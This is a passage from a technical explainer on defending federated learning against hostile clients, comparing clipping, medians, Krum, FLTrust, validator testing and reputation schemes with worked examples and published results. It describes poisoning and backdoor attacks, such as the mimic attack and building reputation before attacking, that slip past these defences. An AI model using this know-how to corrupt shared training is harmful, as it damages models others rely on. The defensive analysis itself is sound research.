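If $v$ is 1.0 and the radius $\tau$ is 0.5, each −9 counts as 0.5 and the result is 0.9. The two stations can't lower it any further, whatever they send. But a poor guess for $v$ makes the result less accurate. If $v$ is 0, the rule also cuts the honest updates to 0.5, and the result is 0.3.

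Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, recommend centred clipping for practical use. They say the right clipping radius depends on how far apart the honest updates are, which the server doesn't know, and they leave setting the radius automatically to future work.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. For the ten stations, the two middle values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. The median would be the same if the hostile stations sent −9 million.

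For each weight, the trimmed mean drops the $\hat f$ smallest and $\hat f$ largest values and averages the rest, where $\hat f$ is the number of hostile clients the server is configured to withstand. Dropping two from each end removes both −9s along with 1.1 and 1.2. The remaining six values add up to 5.7, and their mean is also 0.95.

Both rules need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean also needs a good choice of $\hat f$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules, assuming that all the machines' data come from the same distribution.

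Combining each weight separately can discard honest updates when clients change different weights. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each weight receives one 1 and two 0s, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model learns nothing. The keyboard model in the previous section has the same problem because a client changes only the weights for words that its user typed. With the coordinate-wise median, the model would never learn a word that fewer than half of each round's clients typed.

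### Krum and the geometric median

Krum looks at whole updates and adopts the one closest to its neighbours. If the server expects $q$ hostile clients among $n$, it gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - q - 2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The lowest score wins. With ten stations and $q = 2$, the server adds up the squared distances to the six nearest neighbours. A station that sent 1.0 scores 0.08, and the stations that sent 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.28. Each hostile station has one neighbour at distance zero (the other hostile station), but its next five neighbours are honest stations almost ten units away, and its score is about 492. Krum therefore returns 1.0.

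Krum assumes that a single client can represent all the honest ones, and it discards the other nine updates in every round. Multi-Krum, which was among the defences in Zhao's comparison, reduces this problem by averaging several low-scoring updates. Krum is also slow with many clients because the server has to compare every pair of updates.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

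$$\arg\min_v \sum_{k=1}^{n} \|v - \Delta_k\|$$

For a single weight, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For several weights, it can be quite different from the median of each weight taken separately. In the example of three clients that each change a different weight by 1, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean, so the model does learn.

The geometric median has no closed formula, so the server approaches it in steps. It takes a weighted average that gives less weight to updates farther from the current estimate, uses the result as the new estimate, and repeats. Because the median minimizes the sum of distances, not squared distances, a very distant update has no more influence than a moderately distant one. A hostile majority can still place the median anywhere, and a large honest group can dominate a smaller one.

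### Averaging before combining

Each of these rules works better when honest updates are similar, so several methods first make them more similar. Honest updates differ partly by chance, because each client computes its gradient on a small random batch, and another batch would give a slightly different result. Baruch's attack hides false values inside this random variation.

With momentum, the client sends a running average of its gradients $g$ instead of the latest one:

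$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, momentum averages over roughly the last ten batches, which leaves much less random variation to disguise an attacker's updates. But it doesn't reduce lasting differences between clients' data. It also works best when clients return round after round, as hospitals do, because a phone that takes part only once has no history to average.

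Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which reduces both kinds of difference. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. But one hostile update can spoil its whole group, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of size $s$ can therefore multiply the hostile share by $s$. For example, the median of updates from ten stations withstands three hostile stations. If the server first averages the updates in pairs and the three hostile stations land in different pairs, three of the five averages are bad and the attacker controls the median. With random pairing, this happens in two thirds of rounds.

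*Fixing by Mixing* recommends nearest-neighbour mixing instead. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n - \hat f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. With $\hat f = 2$, each honest station's eight closest updates are the eight honest ones, so all eight honest values become exactly 1.0. The server averages each −9 with the other −9 and six honest values, which gives about −1.54. The median rises from 0.95 to 1.0.

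### Three rural stations

Now suppose all ten stations are honest. Seven in cities send 1, and three in the countryside, where traffic follows a different pattern, send −1. The mean is 0.4, which correctly reflects all ten. The median, the trimmed mean with $\hat f = 3$, Krum and the geometric median all return 1, the same result they would give if the rural stations had not taken part.

If the three rural stations were attackers, the server would have received the same ten numbers, but the right answer would be 1. A rule that uses only these values gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

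Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this weakness. In the mimic attack, all the hostile clients copy the update of the same honest client. Filtering by value can't remove the copies without also removing the original. Suppose four honest stations send 1 and four send −1, so their mean and median are both 0. If two hostile stations also send 1, the mean rises to 0.2, but the median rises to 1.

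Their experiments on handwritten digits show how much this can reduce accuracy. In one test, 20 honest clients held heterogeneous data in which each digit was rarer than the one before, and there was no attack. In the other, five of 25 clients used the mimic attack. The table gives the percentage accuracy on heterogeneous data, with and without bucketing in pairs.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
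|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, when a rule's accuracy fell below 90% without an attack, the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. When the clients' data were identically distributed, every rule reached at least 97% accuracy without an attack and at least 90% with one. The plain mean does well here because mimic updates are ordinary in size, but it would fail if two clients sent −9.

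### How small the error can get

To compare rules, theorists ask how far the result can be from the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates differ. Since the server doesn't know which $f$ clients are hostile, any set $S$ of $n - f$ updates might be the honest ones. A rule with output $F$ has the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every such set with average $\bar x_S$,

$$\|F - \bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar x_S\|^2$$

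The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the updates in $S$. The rural stations show why $\kappa$ can't be zero. A rule that withstands three hostile stations has to return exactly 1, because the seven city stations might be the honest ones, and their variance is zero. But the honest ones might instead be the three rural stations and four of the city ones. Their average is 1/7 and their variance is 48/49, so an answer of 1 is off by 6/7. The squared error is 36/49, or 0.75 times the variance. This matches the general lower limit on $\kappa$, $f/(n-2f)$, which is 3/4 for three hostile stations in ten.

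Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, list the coefficients that theorists have proved for the main rules. Putting two cases into their formulas gives the following values (for a close variant of Krum):

| Rule | 2 hostile of 10 | 2 hostile of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.1 | 4.2 |
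| Geometric median | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Krum | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.33 | 0.02 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors may be far smaller. Of the four rules, only the trimmed mean has an error bound that approaches zero as the share of hostile clients falls. It averages nearly all the updates when $\hat f$ is small, whereas the others return a central point even when there are few attackers. Mixing each update with its neighbours before applying Krum lowers Krum's bound for 100 clients from 6.1 to about 1.2.

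An error in one round might not matter if later rounds corrected it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that they can't always do so. Let $\delta$ be the hostile share and $\zeta^2$ the limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean gradient. For any training method, there are clients for which the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss at the final model, which would be zero at the best model, is at least a fixed multiple of

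$$\delta\, \zeta^2$$

If either the hostile share or the heterogeneity doubles, so does this floor. More rounds don't lower it.

There is an exception when the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same best model, so these clients agree more as training proceeds, and attackers stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model in this case if the clients' differences are small enough given the share of clients that are hostile. They think most real deep-learning models are large enough. But no model can fit the data of two clients that give the same input different labels, a form of heterogeneity that Avent and colleagues list.

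Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that a fixed limit such as $\zeta^2$ is unrealistic even for simple problems. In their example, two clients fit a straight line with a single weight $\theta$. One client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0, so the further training starts from the best value, the more they differ. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the differences grow with the honest clients' average gradient $\nabla L$:

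$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla L_i - \nabla L\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

$G$ measures the differences that remain at the best model, and $B$ measures how fast they grow away from it. Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless the hostile share satisfies

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

This limit is the breakdown point. When $B = 0$, it is one half, as in earlier theory. At $B = 1$ it falls to a third, so ten stations could include at most three hostile ones. At $B = 2$ it is a sixth, which allows only one hostile station in ten.

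The proof works like the rural example. It constructs two equally large groups of clients that are best served by different models, and either group might be the hostile one. The remaining clients are honest, and all models suit them almost equally well. If the hostile share reaches the breakdown point, the best models for the two groups can lie arbitrarily far apart, and any model the server chooses will be very bad for one group.

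Below the breakdown point, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n - (2+B^2)f}\; G^2$$

If three in ten stations are hostile, the fraction rises from 0.75 at $B = 0$ to 3 at $B = 1$, so the unavoidable error quadruples.

Allouah and colleagues also looked for the breakdown point experimentally. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of a single digit, and one to nine hostile clients that reversed the sign of their updates. The server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then applied the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. Every combination failed once more than a quarter of the clients were hostile, which took only four hostile clients. One digit per client is about as heterogeneous as data can be, so most real systems should tolerate a somewhat larger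 share, but an operator can't rely on the median to reach the textbook limit of one half.

### Guessing the number of hostile clients

The trimmed mean, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing all require the server to choose $\hat f$, the number of bad clients to guard against. If the true number $f$ is larger, these methods can fail. When two stations send −9 and the server trims only one value from each end, one −9 remains and the mean of the remaining eight values is −0.28. The attacker can make this mean arbitrarily low by having both stations send lower values.

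Choosing $\hat f$ too high costs accuracy instead. Chen and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable coefficient is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

which grows with $\hat f$ even if nobody attacks. With three honest rural stations, no attackers and $\hat f = 3$, this fraction is 3/7. The rule returns 1 although the average of all ten is 0.4, and the squared error of 0.36 is exactly 3/7 of the variance, 0.84. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had already analysed the case without attackers and found that the worst-case error increases with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate.

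Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on CIFAR-10, using 16 clients and the trimmed mean. In the attacked runs, four clients sent random noise. Here is the accuracy in per cent for the most heterogeneous and the most similar client data they tried:

| Assumed hostile clients | Heterogeneous, none hostile | Heterogeneous, four hostile | Similar, none hostile | Similar, four hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
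| 0 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 12.9 | 79.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 78.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

Assuming three attackers when there are four reduces accuracy to 25.7% when clients have similar data and to 11.5% when their data is heterogeneous. Random guessing would score 10%. Overestimating the number of attackers reduces accuracy only slightly with similar data, but with heterogeneous data, assuming four attackers when there are none lowers it by 17 percentage points.

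Suppose an operator believes that either none or four of the 16 clients are hostile. Assuming four gives better expected accuracy if the chance of an attack is above about 3% when clients hold similar data, or about 28% when their data is heterogeneous. This calculation leaves out the operator's ability to react. A model with 10% accuracy is obviously broken, and the operator could retrain it with a stricter rule. A subtle attack would not cause such an obvious failure, and Chen and colleagues tested only random noise.

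The server also has to decide how to weight clients. Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data, and a median can use the same weights. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of robust rules on data from real hospitals, notes that the breakdown point then depends on the share of data instead of the number of clients. The hospital that holds 900 of the 1,000 scans would determine every weighted median alone. Equal weights avoid this, but they count a clinic with five scans as much as that hospital.

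The study also notes that if a large hospital turns hostile, the model loses accuracy partly because of the attack and partly because it no longer learns from that hospital's honest data. Even a perfect defence could prevent only the first loss, so the fair baseline for measuring the damage is a model trained without that hospital.

### When the plain mean does better

These limits all apply to clients that may send any update. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a weaker attacker, who falsifies the labels in the training data but runs the training program correctly. They found that the plain mean can withstand this attack better than the trimmed mean, centred clipping and other robust rules.

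This is because false labels can change an update by only a limited amount. As the previous section explained, an example pushes the score of label $c$ by $y_c - p_c$, which lies between −1 and 1. Replacing the true label with a false one shifts two of these pushes by one unit each, no matter which false label is used. Peng and colleagues prove such a limit for a simple classifier and find in experiments that it also holds for neural networks.

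If a share $\delta$ of the clients is poisoned and every poisoned update is within $A$ of the honest average, the plain mean differs from that average by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule such as the median may have a larger error just because honest clients differ. Suppose six honest city stations send 1, three honest rural stations send −1, and a tenth station sends −1 because of false labels. The honest average is 1/3. The mean of all ten is 0.2, an error of 0.13, and the median is 1, an error of 0.67.

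Peng and colleagues proved that when clients' data differ enough from one another, no rule can beat the plain mean by more than a constant factor, whatever share of the clients is poisoned. They tested the mean with 10% of clients poisoned, compared with 0.1% or less in Shejwalkar's earlier argument for plain averaging.

This result holds only if the attacker runs the prescribed program. If the tenth station sends −9 instead of −1, the mean becomes −0.6 and its error 0.93, while the median is still 1. With −9,000, the mean is useless. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) similarly finds, in both proofs and experiments, that clients that can send anything harm a model's performance on new data more than clients that only poison their data.

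Peng's example is an email provider that trains a spam filter. A hostile user can mark spam as legitimate but can't alter the training software. The result should also cover honest labelling mistakes, which may be the most common fault in hospital data. It doesn't cover a hospital that runs modified code. It also doesn't cover every data error, since a base station whose counter reads ten times too high can send an update ten times too large while running unmodified code.

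The mean also limits only the model's overall error. In Tolpegin's label-flipping experiments, overall accuracy didn't show the damage to one class. Tolpegin's clients held similar data, unlike Peng's, but an operator who cares about a rare class would still need to check accuracy on that class separately.

### Methods from 2026

Recent methods mostly try to overcome these limits by giving the server extra information. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the server compute a reference direction from a small trusted dataset and pull every update towards it. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and EMNIST (handwritten characters), with only some clients taking part in each round. They report that it was more robust than the geometric median and FLTrust when the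 data were very heterogeneous and many clients were hostile.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, don't need trusted data, but the server has to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. It needs no estimate of the number of attackers, which may change from round to round as hostile clients switch between honest and false updates. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they differ most, so that each becomes a point on a plane.
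2. It groups points that lie close together, using the distance between two known honest clients to decide what counts as close.
3. It keeps the group around the known honest clients and, for the moment, any isolated points.
4. A small neural network adds artificial points along the edge of the honest group. The server then groups the points again, so that an isolated honest client near the edge can join.
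5. It averages the real updates in the final group and discards the artificial points.

Zhang and colleagues report better results than existing defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the news-recommendation dataset MIND, whether the share of hostile clients is small or large. Their method relies on two patterns they observed. Hostile updates are usually further from honest ones than honest ones are from each other, and hostile updates tend to resemble one another. Mouri's attack, in which hostile clients work separately and add steps of ordinary length, might break both patterns.

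Knowing a few honest clients can help with the rural stations. If the server knows that one of the three rural stations is honest, it has good reason to accept an update of −1, although an attacker could still copy that update. But if all the known honest stations are in cities, the updates may well differ most along the direction that separates city from countryside, and the server would then discard the rural group as hostile.

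## Testing each update against trusted data and past behaviour

Robust aggregation compares the updates with one another, so it can't tell three honest rural stations from three attackers who send the same numbers. A server can also judge an update by applying it to a copy of the global model and measuring how well the resulting model performs. It then accepts, rejects or down-weights the update. The test requires examples with known answers, which can come from a reference dataset (a small dataset that the server trusts) or from other clients. If clients take part in many rounds, the server can also consider their past behaviour.

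### Rejecting updates that raise the error

Fang and colleagues adapted two defences from earlier work on data poisoning. For each client, the server builds the new global model with and without that client's update and tests both versions on the reference dataset. Error-rate rejection discards the clients whose updates add the most wrong answers, and loss-based rejection discards those whose updates raise the loss most. *Federated Learning* (2022) notes that a server can also combine the two. Contribution values, which estimate how much each client's data is worth, also rely on comparing the model with and without a client's update.

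Suppose the single weight in the ten-station example starts at 0 and the loss on the reference dataset is $(w-1)^2$, so the best value is 1. If the two hostile stations send −9, the mean is −1.0 and the loss is 4. Removing one of the −9s changes the mean to −0.11 and lowers the loss to 1.2. Removing a station that sent 1.0 instead changes the mean to −1.2 and raises the loss to 4.9. The server can therefore identify the hostile stations as the source of the damage. If the hostile stations send 0.8, however, removing one of them has exactly the same effect on the loss as removing the honest station that sent 0.8.

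Loss is more sensitive than error rate. If an update lowers the model's probability for the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gets the answer right, so the error rate doesn't change, but the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51. With 100 reference examples, the error rate can only move in steps of one percentage point, so it would miss most small attacks. Fang and colleagues found that one of their two defences worked well against their own attacks in some cases, but neither was good enough in others.

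Building a model without each client in turn is slow when there are many clients. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, instead apply each update on its own. With $L$ for the loss on a few reference examples, an update $\Delta$ gets the score

$$L(w) - L(w+\Delta) - \rho\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

The first two terms measure how much the update reduces the loss, and the last penalizes large updates. The server drops a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. With $\rho = 0.01$, a station that sends 1.0 scores 0.99, one that sends 0.8 scores 0.95, and one that sends −9 scores about −100.

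Zeno doesn't need an honest majority, because it ranks updates by their effect on trusted data. It can work with a single honest client if the server drops at least as many updates as there are hostile clients, but the operator still has to guess how many clients are hostile. If the reference data come from a city, an honest rural station that sends −1 gets a score of −3, so a server that drops three updates would drop all three rural stations.

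### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the reference dataset for training as well as for judging. In each round, the server trains the global model on its own small dataset, just as a client would, and obtains an update $g_0$. It then processes the clients' updates $g_i$ in four steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and its own, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed:

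$$c_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}$$

2. It sets negative values to zero. The result is the client's trust score, $s_i = \max(c_i, 0)$.
3. It rescales each update to the length of its own, $\bar g_i = g_i\,\|g_0\|/\|g_i\|$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

One weight is too few to illustrate this, because after rescaling every accepted update would equal the server's own. So take a model with two weights, a server whose update is (1, 0), and three clients:

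| Client's update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−3, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| (6, 8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The weighted sum is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.00, 0.96). Dividing by the total score of 1.4 gives about (0.71, 0.69). A plain mean would give (1.27, 2.87), mostly because of the third client's long update.

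Setting negative scores to zero limits how far hostile clients can move the combined update away from the server's. If the second client kept its score of −1, the scores would add up to only 0.4, and the result would be (5.0, 2.4), more than five times as long as the server's update. When negative scores are set to zero, the combined update is an average of vectors that are all as long as the server's update and less than 90° from it in direction. Its distance from the server's update is therefore less than $\sqrt{2}$ times that length, whatever the hostile clients send.

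The rescaling also lengthens short updates, so a client that sends (0.008, 0.006) counts as much as one that sends (0.8, 0.6). Cao and colleagues chose this because they reasoned that short updates are more likely to be honest, but it also magnifies updates from clients that have very little to contribute.

The FLTrust paper tests the method on five image datasets and one of phone movement data, with 100 reference examples and a fifth of the clients hostile. The attacks include a version of Fang's attack adapted to FLTrust, in which the attacker knows the server's update and every honest client's update. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the final model misclassified, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of images with a trigger that the model classified as the attacker wanted.

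| | Plain mean | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16 | 54 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Attack designed for Krum | 24 | 90 | 52 | 64 | 18 |
| Attack designed for trimmed mean and median | 81 | 51 | 72 | 75 | 20 |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 90 | 58 | 69 | 82 | 20 |
| Success of a scaled-up backdoor | 100 | 7 | 96 | 96 | 2 |

Krum and the trimmed mean performed this badly even though the server knew the exact number of hostile clients. FLTrust doesn't need that number. On handwritten digits with identically distributed data, it kept the error rate at 4% with 60% of the clients hostile, the same rate as plain averaging had without an attack.

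Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using digits with heterogeneous data. The full method had an error rate of 5% without an attack and at most 6% under any attack. A model trained on the 100 reference examples alone got 21% wrong, so the clients' data contributed a good deal. Without setting negative scores to zero, the error was 28% even with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. Without the rescaling, the error was 94% under the scaled-up backdoor attack.

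Adding the server's own update to the average with a score of 1 raised the error under the attack designed for FLTrust to 94%. Cao and colleagues explain that the reference dataset is small and may differ from the clients' data, so giving the server's update the top score takes weight away from honest clients.

They also prove a limit on how far the trained model can be from the best one, however many clients are hostile. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and reference data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The limit grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $|D_0|$ the number of reference examples. For 100,000 weights and 100 examples, this factor is about 32, so the limit is probably too loose to be useful for neural networks of realistic size. The experiments, including Mouri's later ones with XFED, are better evidence.

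### Where the reference data come from

A hundred examples are cheap to collect for many tasks. According to Cao and colleagues, Google has its employees type with Gboard to create a clean dataset for next-word prediction, and a company building a digit recogniser can pay people to label some digits. A network operator could take measurements at a few inspected base stations. But for a rare disease, a hundred reliably labelled scans might be most of those that exist.

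In the main FLTrust experiments, the server drew its reference examples at random from the clients' clean data, which a real federated server can't do. If Google collected reference text from its employees instead, for example, that text probably wouldn't represent how all of its users write. Cao and colleagues also tested biased reference datasets, with too many examples of one class. They report that FLTrust works well as long as the reference data don't differ too much from the overall training data. An operator can't easily check how large that difference is.

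A bad reference dataset can reverse the trust scores. Suppose wrong labels change the server's update in the example above from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The client that sent (−3, 0) now has a trust score of 1, the other two have 0, and the new combined update is (−1, 0). A reference dataset that is correct but comes only from cities can exclude the rural stations, because FLTrust gives no weight to updates that point away from the server's, however many stations send them.

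Some servers enlarge the reference dataset with generated data. Li and colleagues did this in GuardFed, a defence that also protects fairness between groups. They gave the server 1% of the original training data and had it generate another 4%. The generator records how the values in each column are distributed and how the columns vary together, then draws new rows with the same properties. These rows add no new information about the clients, so they won't represent rural customers, for example, if the original sample contains none.

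### A test sees only what it measures

Li and colleagues also measured how FLTrust affects fairness, using COMPAS, a set of court records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Hostile clients reversed the recorded race in their data. When data was identically distributed across clients, FLTrust's accuracy barely changed, from 64.5% to 63.7%, but the gap in true positive rate between racial groups nearly doubled, from 0.103 to 0.196.

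GuardFed adds this gap to the trust score. The server runs each client's model on the reference data, measures the gap $F_i$, and computes

$$s_i \, e^{-\tau F_i}$$

where $s_i$ is FLTrust's score and $\tau$ sets how severely unfairness counts. If $\tau$ is 5, a gap of 0.2 reduces the score to 37% of its value. The server then averages only the updates above a threshold. Under the same attack, the gap was 0.004 and the accuracy 65.4%. The operator has to name the groups in advance, however, and the reference data must record who belongs to which.

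A backdoor exploits the same weakness if the reference dataset doesn't contain the trigger. Cao and colleagues had a fifth of the clients plant a backdoor in a digit classifier that the server trained by plain averaging on heterogeneous data. The trigger worked every time. On ordinary digits, the model got 2% wrong, compared with 4% without the attack, so the poisoned model would have scored better in a test on clean data. Cao and colleagues suspect the attackers' additional examples made the training data more varied.

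FLTrust limited the success of backdoors to 3% on all six datasets. But the attackers relied on multiplying their updates by the number of clients, which the rescaling undoes. The attack designed for FLTrust aimed to raise the error rate, not to plant a backdoor. A more careful attacker might keep its update close to the server's direction and put the backdoor into weights that the reference data hardly affect. In the two-weight example, the server's update leaves the second weight unchanged, yet the client that sent (0.8, 0.6) has a trust score of 0.8. The client's change of 0.6 to the second weight could be useful learning from data the server lacks, or it could be a backdoor.

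### Letting other clients do the testing

The clients together hold far more varied data than the server does, so the server can ask some of them to test the others' updates. In *FLShield* (2024), Kabir, Song and colleagues use the clients' own data to validate local models before the server combines them, so the server needs no reference dataset. They report that this stopped various poisoning and backdoor attacks, including one by an attacker who knew the defence. Other methods, such as BaFFLe, have clients test the combined model instead.

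Client testing could help the rural stations. A rural validator would find that an update of −1 lowers the loss on its own data, which a server with city data would not detect. But if most validators are in cities, the server still has to decide whether one favourable rural report outweighs several unfavourable ones.

Hostile validators can report that a bad update is good or that a good one is bad. Suppose seven validators report how much an update raises the loss. Five honest ones report 0.4, and two hostile ones report −1.0. The mean is zero, which makes the update look harmless, but the median is still 0.4. The server therefore needs a robust rule for combining the reports as well, and this rule has the same weakness when honest reports differ.

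It also needs enough validators. If 20 of 100 clients are hostile and the server picks five validators at random, hostile validators will form a majority in about 5% of rounds, or roughly ten rounds out of 200. With fifteen validators, this happens in about 0.2% of rounds, but three times as many clients have to download and test the updates. Validators also see other clients' updates, which can reveal private data. Cryptographic protocols such as SLVR are designed to run this kind of test without showing anyone an individual update.

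### Low confidence as a warning sign

Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating malicious model fusion in federated learning via confidence-aware defense*, start from the idea that poisoning makes a client's model less certain of its predictions. After training, each client calculates a confidence score for every example in its own data and sends the server the average along with its update. The score depends on the loss $\ell$ of the example:

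$$\sigma = \exp\left(-W\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\max\left(-\tfrac{2}{e},\ \tfrac{\ell - \log C}{\lambda}\right)\right)\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\lambda$ controls how strongly the loss affects the score, and $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $x e^x$. A model that gives all classes the same probability has a loss of $\log C$ and scores 1. Lower losses give higher scores, up to about 2.72.

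The server rescales the clients' scores to between 0 and 1 and splits them into two clusters. It discards updates from clients in the lower cluster and averages the remaining updates, giving more weight to clients with higher confidence and to those with more data.

The experiments used 50 clients with heterogeneous data. On CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the clients hostile, the method reached about 69% to 70% accuracy, barely better than the best existing defences. With half of the clients using Baruch's attack, it reached 64%, while plain averaging fell to 13% and none of the other defences exceeded 24%. With three quarters of the clients hostile, it reached 57%. It can tolerate a hostile majority because it doesn't rely on the larger cluster being honest.

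But these attackers reported their confidence truthfully. Those that tampered with their updates ran the resulting model on their own training data and sent the true score. A real attacker could send a high score instead, and the server can't recalculate it without the client's data. Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues acknowledge that hostile clients may alter their scores, and leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. They also warn that the scores may leak information about a client's data.

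The method seems better suited to finding faulty clients, which have no reason to lie, though how well it works probably depends on the kind of fault. The score measures how well a client's model fits the client's own labels. Random labels, which the data poisoning experiments used, are hard to fit. But if a hospital consistently swaps two diagnosis codes, its model can easily learn the swapped codes and will have a low loss and a high score.

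The server also always discards some clients' updates, because it splits the scores into two clusters and rejects the lower one. If ten honest clients score between 2.0 and 2.2, the server rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 and still rejects the lower cluster, which may just be the clients with the hardest data.

### Reputation over many rounds

A server that keeps records can give less weight to a client that has behaved suspiciously before. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, score each client on three things:

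- **Consistency.** How closely the update's direction matches the average of the client's earlier updates.
- **Anomaly.** How far the update is from the average of all updates in the round, relative to their usual spread. The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then falls exponentially, so a distance of 4.5 scores 0.37.
- **Participation.** How regularly the client takes part and how steady its response times are.

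The server combines the three into one reputation between 0 and 1, with weights that change during training. It trusts clients above a threshold, reduces the influence of those below it, and excludes those below half the threshold. A client starts at 0.5, gains 0.05 for a good round and loses 0.15 for a suspicious one. The server also shortens any update that is longer than the median.

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients, ten per round, for 200 rounds. When hostile clients sent random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2% with 5% of clients hostile and fell only to 85.1% with 30% hostile. The most valuable part of the design was reducing the influence of doubtful clients instead of excluding them. Removing it lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average, while removing the participation score lowered it by 2.8.

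More careful attackers did much better. The table shows the accuracy when a fifth of the clients are malicious. SVHN is a dataset of house number photos.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest in 70% of rounds, hostile in 30% | 92.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| Honest update mixed with a small steady drift | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| Baruch's attack | 86.3 | 29.3 | 22.6 |

The paper labels the figures in the last two rows as accuracy in one table and as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in another. Whichever measure is correct, FLARE failed against Baruch's attack on the two harder datasets. Younesi and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

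The consistency score may help to explain why steady attacks are hard to catch. It compares a client with its own past, so a client that has sent harmful updates in the same direction since the first round looks perfectly consistent, and a base station whose counter has always been wrong does too. A station that reports accurate data may score lower when a new shopping centre nearby changes its traffic.

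The gains and losses also determine how often a client can misbehave without losing reputation. The paper doesn't make clear how the server combines this running total with the three scores, so the figures here use the total alone. A client that is hostile in three rounds out of ten, like the attacker in the first row of the table, gains 0.35 and loses 0.45 over those rounds, so its reputation slowly falls. That rate is only slightly above one round in four, where the gains and losses cancel out. At one round in five, the reputation rises even if the server notices every attack.

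A malicious client can build up trust before attacking. After ten good rounds, its reputation reaches the maximum of 1. If it then attacks in every round, the server accepts its updates with reputations of 1, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25 before excluding it, assuming a threshold of 0.5. Together, these updates carry as much weight as 3.75 fully trusted ones. Bagdasaryan's backdoor needed only one round, but it also needed a greatly enlarged update, which FLARE would shorten.

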